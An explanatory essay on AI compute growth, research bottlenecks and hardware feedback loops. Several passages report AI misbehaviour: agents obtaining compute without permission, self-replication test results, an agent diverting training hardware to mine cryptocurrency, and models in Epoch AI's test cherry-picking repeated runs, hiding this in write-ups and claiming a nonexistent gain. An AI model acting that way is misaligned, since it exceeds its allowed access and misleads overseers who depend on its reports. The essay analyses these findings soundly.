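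AI companies could also get grid connections sooner if their data centres were able to use less power when the grid is under strain. In 2025 the startup Emerald AI reported a trial in Phoenix in which its software cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25 percent for three hours. The software slowed or postponed jobs that could wait. The trial covered only one small cluster and did not show that a larger site would get its connection earlier.

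There is much less evidence on AI's use in data-centre design and purchasing. Software companies sell AI tools for planning sites and forecasting demand, but it is hard to find measurements of how much capacity these tools have added. Better forecasts could be valuable. If Anthropic's short-term compute cost 50 percent more than its usual contracts (an assumed figure), the $5 billion it spent on it in the third quarter included a premium of about $1.7 billion. It is unknown whether AI would have predicted the extra demand better than Anthropic's planners did.

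### Would an agent seek compute for itself?

The third route covers agents that obtain compute without permission, for their own purposes. It does not include an agent that rents a server within a budget set by its user, because that agent is helping the user obtain compute.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources, because they help it achieve that goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into "instrumental convergence", the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, including staying in operation and gaining resources. Compute would be an obvious target, since an AI system could use it to plan better or run more copies of itself.

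*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that in many decision problems with certain symmetries, most goals favor choices that keep more outcomes available. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, where the first leads to one final outcome and the second to a choice of three. If the agent's goal assigns each outcome a value at random, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the second door is the right choice for three quarters of possible goals. With nine outcomes behind the second door, it is right for nine tenths. Being switched off resembles the first door because it leaves an agent with very few outcomes, while having more resources often resembles the second.

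The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that even rational agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more choices later. He found no such general tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

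Gallow and Turner's team agree that keeping options open is useful for many goals, but they disagree about how far this supports the older claim about resources. Extra compute gives an agent more options, but obtaining it can reduce them by taking time or leading people to shut the agent down. An agent asked to fix one software fault may have no use for more compute once the fault is gone.

The theorems also describe agents that choose perfectly and have goals drawn from a very wide range. Real models choose imperfectly, and developers train them towards particular goals. Training could make models less likely to seek resources than the theorems suggest if it teaches them to respect limits, or more likely if it rewards them for finishing long tasks in which extra compute helps. The theorems alone don't show which effect is stronger in a particular model.

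### What tests of this ability have found

*RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025) tested models on 20 groups of tasks related to obtaining resources and copying themselves to other machines. When allowed ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The paper concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

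The UK AI Security Institute, which developed the benchmark, later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores probably understate what the best models can now do. The tests measure ability in simplified settings, not how often a model would try to obtain compute without being asked.

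Some evidence of such behaviour comes from outside these tests. A research team linked to Alibaba reported that an agent had diverted some of its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

### How the three routes compare

If Anthropic's spending stays at its third-quarter level, it and OpenAI will together spend nearly $80 billion on compute in 2026. Subtracting OpenAI's expected cash burn of $45 billion leaves roughly $35 billion of compute that customers pay for.

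| Route | Rough size in 2026 | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue spent on compute | $35 billion at two companies | Good for Anthropic, weaker for OpenAI |
| AI in data-centre operation | $1 billion, if all the compute these companies use had gained 1.4 percent | Good for cooling, poor for design and purchasing |
| Agents acting on their own account | No known significant amount | Test scores and one reported case |

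An agent would need a lot of money to change this ranking. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million would rent about 57 H100s for a year. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 30,000 times as many. Even a small amount of compute could matter for safety if an agent used it to keep running where its developer could not monitor it or switch it off.

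## Is research progress held back by compute or by researchers?

AI research needs ideas and the computing power to test them, so a shortage of either can slow it down. METR estimates that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast since late 2025, mostly because of help from AI. Limited compute has therefore not prevented a speed-up there so far, but it could still prevent a larger one. Some of the gain also probably came from giving researchers more compute.

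### What experiments add

A developer can use compute to train a bigger model or to run experiments that lead to better training methods. Scaling laws don't measure the return on the second use. Researchers can rarely tell whether a new method will work without testing it. They write the code, train one small model with the method and another without it, and compare the two. If the method looks promising, they try it on larger models, because some improvements get larger or smaller as models grow.

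Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is useless unless researchers come up with experiments worth running.

AI agents now do part of this work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reports that agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In economic models, all of this counts as labour, whether a person or an agent does it. But a chip that is running an agent can't test the agent's ideas at the same time, so Cunningham and colleagues separate the compute that runs agents from the compute used for experiments.

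### Two formulas for combining labour and compute

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, models the pace of software progress as

pace = *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>

In this Cobb-Douglas function, *L* is research labour and *C* is compute for experiments, both relative to their starting levels. Quadrupling labour with the same compute multiplies the pace by 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.1. Quadrupling both quadruples the pace.

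Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines four times the labour as AI help that a company would value as much as having each of its technical staff do four hours of work every hour without AI. This is worth more than hiring four times as many people, because they would have to coordinate with one another.

The second formula lets the inputs be harder to exchange. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights on labour and compute,

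pace = (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*C*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case each is of little use without the other. A σ of 1 gives a Cobb-Douglas function. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1 / (0.5/*L* + 0.5/*C*). Quadrupling labour while compute stays fixed then gives 1 / (0.125 + 0.5), or 1.6 times the original pace. As labour grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and the pace approaches 1/0.5, or twice the original.

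| Labour, with compute fixed | Pace, Greenblatt's formula | Pace, σ = 0.8 | Pace, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 5.3 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 16 | 2 |

The formulas give similar results in the first row but very different ones in the last. Early evidence from modest gains in labour is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI did all the research.

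### Attempts to estimate substitutability

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) contains the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies. The estimate is based on how a company's mix of compute and researchers changes with their relative prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries and companies shift heavily towards it, the two must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. If the mix barely changes, substitution is probably difficult.

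The two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, which counts all research compute alike, labour and compute were strong substitutes. In the other, which accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments near the scale of the best models, σ was about zero. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten experiments the size of its largest model. If its research compute and the compute needed to train its largest model both grow tenfold, it can still run only ten. The baseline model treats this as a tenfold increase in research compute, while the other treats it as no change.

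The answer therefore depends on how large experiments have to be. Researchers learn a lot from small ones, as DeepMind did before it built Chinchilla. More efficient training methods also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of ability. But small experiments can miss improvements that help mainly at large scale, such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The truth probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between the two models.

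The data are also weak. Only a few companies do this kind of research, they pay staff largely in shares whose value has changed enormously, and some get their compute through partnerships instead of at market prices. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute as a bottleneck mixed. Some theorists leave this bottleneck out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does so, but acknowledges that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, which could compare similar researchers with different amounts of compute.

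### METR's study of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

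METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

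| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| AECI | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. In that case, the speed-up would be much smaller than twofold. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

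METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure, so readers can only take that number as the expert judgement of people who saw the data.

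Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but METR and Anthropic used some of the same data.

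### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI really has doubled the overall pace, it must have raised research labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the study, sets out the reasoning:

1. Effective compute grows through better methods and through larger training runs. If only the methods improve faster, they have to more than double their pace for the total to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
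2. Better methods come from labour and experiments. If the two are equally important in a Cobb-Douglas function, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Each improvement makes the next harder to find. Keeping up the faster pace for months takes still more labour, so the figure may now be about 10.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency tenfold, efficiency has to improve about 2.7 times as fast (2 + ln(5)/ln(10)) to double their combined exponential growth rate, assuming compute growth stays the same.

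Direct estimates of the gain in research labour vary widely. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even an eightfold gain in coding productivity would imply a smaller gain in research labour, because coding is only part of research. If coding is half of the work and the rest has not sped up, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times.

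METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of self-reports by using a controlled comparison. Participants tried to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That speed-up is relative to using the older model, not to working without AI, and it comes from a single task with an easily measured goal.

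### Has compute failed to hold research back?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, takes METR's result as evidence against the strongest claims that compute holds back research progress. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that progress sped up about twofold when growth in labour accelerated but growth in compute did not. If compute were a strong bottleneck, the extra labour should have made little difference.

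Davidson's argument depends heavily on which of METR's estimates of the overall speed-up is correct. The formulas support him if the twofold figure is right. Software progress would have had to speed up about 2.7 times, but with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could at most double it. If the true overall speed-up is 1.4 times, software progress needs to be only about 1.7 times as fast. Under the same formula, that would take about five times the labour, which is well within the range of the reports from Anthropic.

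He considers it still possible that compute shortages will appear later, which he thinks was always the most plausible view. Progress could also slow if many improvements work only in ever larger training runs. METR foresaw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too.

### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli disputes how METR divided the credit. He says METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not research compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment becomes more valuable, so Anthropic would want to run more of them. If the price of compute is constant and Greenblatt's formula holds, Anthropic's best response is to raise research compute by the same factor as labour. Labour then accounts for 55 percent of their combined effect and compute for 45 percent. Splitting METR's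 80 percent this way credits AI with 44 percent of the acceleration and research compute with 36 percent, leaving 20 percent for other causes.

Comments from Anthropic's researchers give this some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one who says they are now held back by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. But a shortage of compute does not show that Anthropic provided more of it.

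Anthropic's spending gives a rough test of Tadepalli's division. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's figures into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. For the division to hold, research compute must have risen to about 1.7 times its previous trend. Anthropic's total spending on compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, then 4.8-fold in the following year. That is only about 1.2 times the previous trend, and the company bought some of the latest compute at unusually high prices.

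Research would therefore have needed nearly 1.5 times its previous share of Anthropic's compute. This is possible, but revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, and serving those customers also takes chips. If research's share stayed the same, AI would account for about 68 percent of the acceleration under Greenblatt's formula, which is less than METR's estimate but still a majority. If research's share fell, as it may have, AI's contribution would be larger.

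Tadepalli also considers whether AI might deserve more of the credit because extra compute becomes much more expensive as a company buys more, or because Anthropic was slow to move chips into research. By his calculations, AI would deserve 80 percent of the combined credit only if research compute had grown by less than a third of the optimal amount. He finds this hard to believe because Anthropic's managers must think constantly about where to use their chips. But the spending figures suggest it may have happened, perhaps because customers were competing for the same chips.

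The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic gave research more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could fairly credit AI with the whole gain, since it would not have happened without AI. Tadepalli's division of the gain is more useful for predicting what AI could do with a fixed supply of chips. On his figures, AI's labour alone would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast, instead of 1.7 times.

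Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of the company's compute among three things the public should be able to track, and gives a snapshot of each. Anthropic could help settle the question by also publishing allocation figures going back to 2025, which would show whether research compute rose above its trend.

### Epoch AI's test of an automated researcher

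While METR studied people working with AI, Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project by themselves. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO or had internet access.

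By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for the extra time reduced the figure to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method is run ten times, the best run will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean by luck alone. Their records show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the repeats and Sol's left them out, so people had to check every result.

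Newer models that already knew about SDPO also failed to reconstruct it fully. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore also had trouble carrying out a good idea once they had it. In this test, research quality seems to have mattered more than the supply of compute, although 3,000 GPU-hours is tiny by a leading developer's standards.

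These results are compatible with METR's because AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. In a hypothetical case, researchers once spent 10 percent of their time choosing ideas and judging results, and AI now does the other 90 percent of their work almost instantly. Their labour becomes about ten times as productive, which is roughly the gain that Cotra infers, even though AI can't do the remaining tenth. Productivity could not rise further until people did that tenth faster or AI learned to do it.

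The remaining part may be the hardest to automate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concludes from two case studies that agents make progress when success is easy to verify but can't yet handle more open-ended research. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, so a twofold speed-up on the index doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at choosing what to study.

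## Can AI-designed hardware set off self-sustaining acceleration?

AI-designed hardware could set off self-sustaining acceleration if AI took over most semiconductor research, because that research has historically brought several doublings of chip performance for each doubling of effort. AI does only part of this work today. Even if AI did all of it, each round of improvement would take years, since factories must make the chips and workers must install them. Today's types of chips may also have only about eight more doublings of energy efficiency left.

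### The history of the idea

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modeled this feedback loop with equations. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. He assumed that the pace of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, and that a fixed yearly budget would buy more artificial ones as computers got cheaper. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, costs would halve every two years. If the budget initially bought enough computing to enlarge the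 research community by a tenth each year, the equations gave an infinite number of researchers after about 11 years. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations break down. He also noted that costs had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, such as the transistor.

Engineers already use computers to design computers, but Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten an 18-month doubling time by only a month or so. If the engineers were instead programs running on the chips they designed, the first doubling of speed would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the infinite series of doublings would finish in 36 months. He offered this as an illustration, not a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that factors can encourage one another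 in a loop without growth accelerating.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. The corresponding question for AI is how much extra ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. One argument against self-sustaining acceleration is that many problems take exponentially more compute for each further gain of the same size. Yudkowsky replies that Intel's research spending did grow exponentially, but the computing power of its chips grew faster.

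*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's fullest objections, which concern a single small team whose AI overtakes the rest of the world within days to months. Hanson argues that the high-level design of AI systems has mattered only modestly in 60 years of research, that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware, and that a few geniuses do not produce most advances. These are good reasons to doubt a sudden jump by one team, but weaker reasons to doubt a feedback loop through AI-designed chips, which would involve a whole industry. Hanson himself has predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in between a month and a year.

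### Three loops with different delays

Forethought divides the feedback into three loops. In the first, AI improves software. In the second, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the third, AI and robots build and run the chip factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
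| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for the first two loops together and 90 percent for all three. Its percentages are rough judgements that assume AI already does all the work in the loop and leave out regulation and conflict. It considers the loops with the longest delays the most likely to accelerate.

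Forethought expects AI to take over software research before chip research. Chip specialists pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, so there is less data to train a model on. Many of their experiments also have to take place in a laboratory or factory.

### The condition for acceleration

Whether a loop accelerates depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times performance doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain the condition in words. Here it is in symbols, with *S* for total research and *H* for hardware performance, both starting at 1:

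1. By the definition of *r*, *H* = *S*<sup>*r*</sup>.
2. If AI does all the research and runs on this hardware, the amount of research it does each month is proportional to *H*.
3. Doubling *S* a second time takes twice as much research as doubling it the first time. But *H* is now 2<sup>*r*</sup> times as high, so AI works 2<sup>*r*</sup> times as fast.
4. The second doubling therefore takes 2/2<sup>*r*</sup>, or 2<sup>1−*r*</sup>, times as long as the first.

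| *r* | Performance after total research doubles | Length of the next doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 0.87 |
| 3 | 8 times | 0.25 |
| 5 | 32 times | 0.06 |

Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1, holds steady at 1 and slows if *r* is below 1. Davidson and colleagues give world population as an example of accelerating growth. It was about 200 million in the year 0 and took 1,100 years to double. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population has not doubled again since 2000, and any acceleration of this kind must eventually end.

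The derivation assumes that AI needs no human help, that a constant share of its computing goes to research, and that doubling hardware performance doubles the research. It also assumes that better chips are available as soon as AI has designed them and that *r* never changes.

The *r* values of different loops add up. Suppose that doubling research effort brings 0.6 doublings in software and 0.6 in hardware (invented figures). Effective compute then doubles 1.2 times, which is above the threshold of 1, so the two loops accelerate together although neither would alone. This matters because software is close to the threshold. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for its *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Cotra points out that if the recent speed-up at Anthropic compounded, superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation, long before a new generation of chips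 could have much effect.

### What Moore's law implies

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020) that by 2014 this doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up research spending from 1971 to 2014 at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and divided it by the wages of skilled workers. The rate of growth stayed the same despite the increase in researchers, which contradicts Solomonoff's assumption that the rate would rise in proportion to their number.

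The finding sounds like bad news for acceleration, but the same history gives a high *r*:

1. An 18-fold increase in research effort is 4.2 doublings.
2. Over 43 years, a doubling every two years makes 21.5 doublings of transistor count.
3. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an *r* of about 5.

Strictly, *r* depends on total research to date rather than research per year, but the two grow at the same rate when research effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time.

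Each doubling became harder, but the difficulty grew far more slowly than chips improved. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. If chips had been doing the research, effort could have risen with their performance and would have grown much faster than the difficulty. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an *r* of only about 0.3.

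The estimate of *r* depends on which research is counted. Effort rose 8-fold in the research most relevant to semiconductors, which gives an *r* of about 7. At Intel alone it rose 347-fold, which gives an *r* of about 2.5, but Intel was tiny in 1971, so its growth overstates the industry's. All of these values of *r* are well above 1.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word. By its count, chips were already about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first. On this view, it is not surprising that the latest doubling took more people.

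Davidson and colleagues also start from an *r* of about 5, for performance per dollar. Research needs laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so they assume thinking makes up 60 percent of the input, which reduces *r* to 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips can run more AI researchers and train more capable ones. Finally, they lower it to about 4 because the easiest discoveries are gone, and a little further because experts warn that current technology is nearing its limits.

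A sceptic can accept this arithmetic but doubt that it applies to AI-designed chips. The historical *r* covers the whole industry's research, including the work on manufacturing that made transistors smaller. AI agents have so far mostly designed circuits for existing manufacturing processes, where the known gains are around 10 percent of a block's area, far less than a doubling. To match the historical returns, AI would also have to do the materials science and process engineering. Defenders of the loop can reply that Forethought's estimates are explicitly about a later stage, when AI does this work too, and that today's tools provide little evidence about that stage.

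### What a doubling of chip performance buys

The derivation assumed that twice the hardware performance gives twice the research, which ignores diminishing returns to compute. With an *r* of 3, doubling chip performance takes a 26 percent increase in total research (2<sup>1/3</sup> is 1.26). The loop therefore keeps its pace as long as each doubling of chip performance raises AI's research output by at least 26 percent. The required increase is 15 percent if *r* is 5 and 78 percent if *r* is 1.2.

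A developer could use the better chips to train a better model. Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, doubling training compute cuts the reducible loss by about 10 percent. If research output rose in inverse proportion to that loss (a simple assumption), doubling compute would raise it by 11 percent. That would not be enough to maintain the pace even with an *r* of 5.

The developer could instead run twice as many copies of the same model. If all of them had useful work to do, research output would double. Even if they duplicated much of one another's work and raised output by only 50 percent, that would be enough with an *r* of 3. On these assumptions, the loop can continue despite poor returns to training, because running more copies also increases research output.

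The case for smarter models is stronger if loss is a poor guide to research ability. Davidson and colleagues assume that doubling the size of a training run at least doubles how much work a model does per unit of compute. If the compute used to run the model also doubles, research output would rise at least fourfold. Nobody has measured the effect of training size on chip research, and this is the weakest assumption in their estimate of *r*.

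More copies help only if the model can do the work. If it cannot choose good research directions, the same few people may still have to do so, even with a million copies. Experiments could be another bottleneck, as in AI research, because a new transistor has to go through a real production line. The 60 percent adjustment assumes that extra thinking can replace experiments fairly well. In defence of that assumption, better simulations could reduce the number of experiments, and a richer industry could pay for more test lines.

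Diminishing returns also limit how much faster chip progress improves the models. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* derives a formula for the share of reducible loss that remains after *t* years if a developer uses the same amount of energy every year:

share remaining = (1 + (2<sup>*bt*</sup> − 1) / (*b* ln 2))<sup>−κ</sup>

Here *b* is the number of times efficiency doubles each year and κ is the exponent for compute. With κ at 0.15 and efficiency doubling every two years, 51 percent of the loss would remain after ten years. If AI made efficiency double every year, 33 percent would remain. Chips would be 32 times more efficient than in the slower case, and the remaining loss would be about a third lower.

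A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argues that computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human life, because people don't value computing for itself. But people did the research that improved the chips during those decades, so this history is better evidence about what cheap computing does for consumers than about what happens when computers replace the researchers.

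### Delays in making and installing chips

A feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself can still grow slowly if part of it is delayed. In Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons appeared late. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

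Hardware delays are much longer. Suppose that design takes 24 months, and manufacture and installation take another 18. If AI cuts design to nine months, the time OpenAI reports for Jalapeño, the whole cycle falls from 42 months to 27. Making design 2.7 times as fast therefore makes the cycle only 1.6 times as fast. Even if design were instant, the cycle would still take 18 months, which is 2.3 times as fast as the original.

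The first chips of a new design also make up only a small part of total computing capacity. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, so if buyers bought only the new design, it would provide half of all capacity after seven months. If the number of chips stopped growing and owners replaced a quarter of them each year, replacing half would take two years. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

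| What the cycle includes | Months with slow design | Months with fast design | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design only | 24 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Plus manufacture and installation | 42 | 27 | 1.6 |
| Plus 7 months until the new chips supply half of a growing capacity | 49 | 34 | 1.4 |
| Or plus 24 months to replace half of a fixed number of chips | 66 | 51 | 1.3 |

Companies can start designing a chip before the previous one is ready, so they could release a new chip every nine months. But in the feedback loop, AI running on new chips helps design later ones, and each cycle still takes at least 27 months. A developer could shorten the last step by giving its first new chips to its own researchers.

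Delays limit how often the loop can repeat, but they don't reduce the improvement from each cycle. If *r* is well above 1, each generation of chips could bring a larger improvement than the last, and growth would still accelerate. AI might also shorten the delays. In one of Forethought's scenarios, rapid software progress comes first and produces AI that can speed up factory construction and chip production. In another, software progress stalls after about a thousandfold gain, and the hardware loops start slowly before they speed up.

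### How much better chips can get

As chips approach physical limits, *r* must eventually fall below 1. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how far away those limits are for CMOS, the type of circuit in today's processors. Their model adds the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to send signals along the wires between them. They ran it with many plausible values for each quantity. At 16-bit precision, the median limit was 2.9×10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. Overall, they estimated that efficiency could still improve 50- to 1,000-fold.

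At the recent pace of improvement in the largest data centres, about 1.4-fold a year, chips would reach 200 times the H100's efficiency in about 16 years (range 12 to 21). An accelerating loop would reach that level sooner, but would then have no efficiency gains left to make. For a developer with a fixed supply of power, 200 times the compute would cut reducible loss by about 55 percent under the 2022 law. By Forethought's estimate, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so the remaining efficiency gains would not quite be enough for one.

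Transistor size also imposes a limit. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres.

Other kinds of computer might go much further. Landauer's limit is the least energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the maximum at 3×10<sup>20</sup> erasures per joule and assumes that an 8-bit operation takes about ten erasures. That would allow 3×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule, about three million times today's figure. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory exceed that.

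Nobody has shown how to build a practical AI chip that comes close to this limit. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* is sceptical of most alternatives to CMOS. Superconducting computers have larger components and must be kept extremely cold, and reversible computing would be useful mainly in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove. The essay rates optical computing most promising, because light can carry many signals at once. Believers in the loop can answer that AI researchers might solve problems that people have given up on, but past data on CMOS cannot show how likely that is.

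Ho and colleagues note that energy makes up only a small part of the cost of computing, so chips could keep getting cheaper after their energy efficiency stops improving. They also calculate that chips at the median efficiency limit, running for a year on as much energy as the world used in 2021, could perform about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. That is about ten billion times the compute used to train GPT-4, though most of the increase would have to come from more chips and more power.

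### Robots and automated factories

In the third loop, robots build more robots, which doesn't require better chips. If robots could do all the work of mining materials, building factories and running them, twice as many robots could build twice as much, including more robots. Davidson and colleagues argue that this alone gives an *r* of about 1, and that any improvement in the robots would raise it. They also point out that although scarce materials could lower *r*, innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

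This is the main reason Forethought gives chip production the best odds of acceleration. Chip production also has a lot of room to grow. In 2025 Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply another 3,000-fold, or about 300,000-fold in total. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would allow a further billionfold increase.

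Accelerating growth can still be slow at first. If a set of robots and factories took two years to build another set (an invented figure), production capacity would double every two years. AI computing capacity already doubles much faster than that, but largely because spending on it is growing faster than the world economy, which cannot continue indefinitely. Robots that built more robots would enlarge the economy, and could keep production growing after spending on AI computing levelled off.

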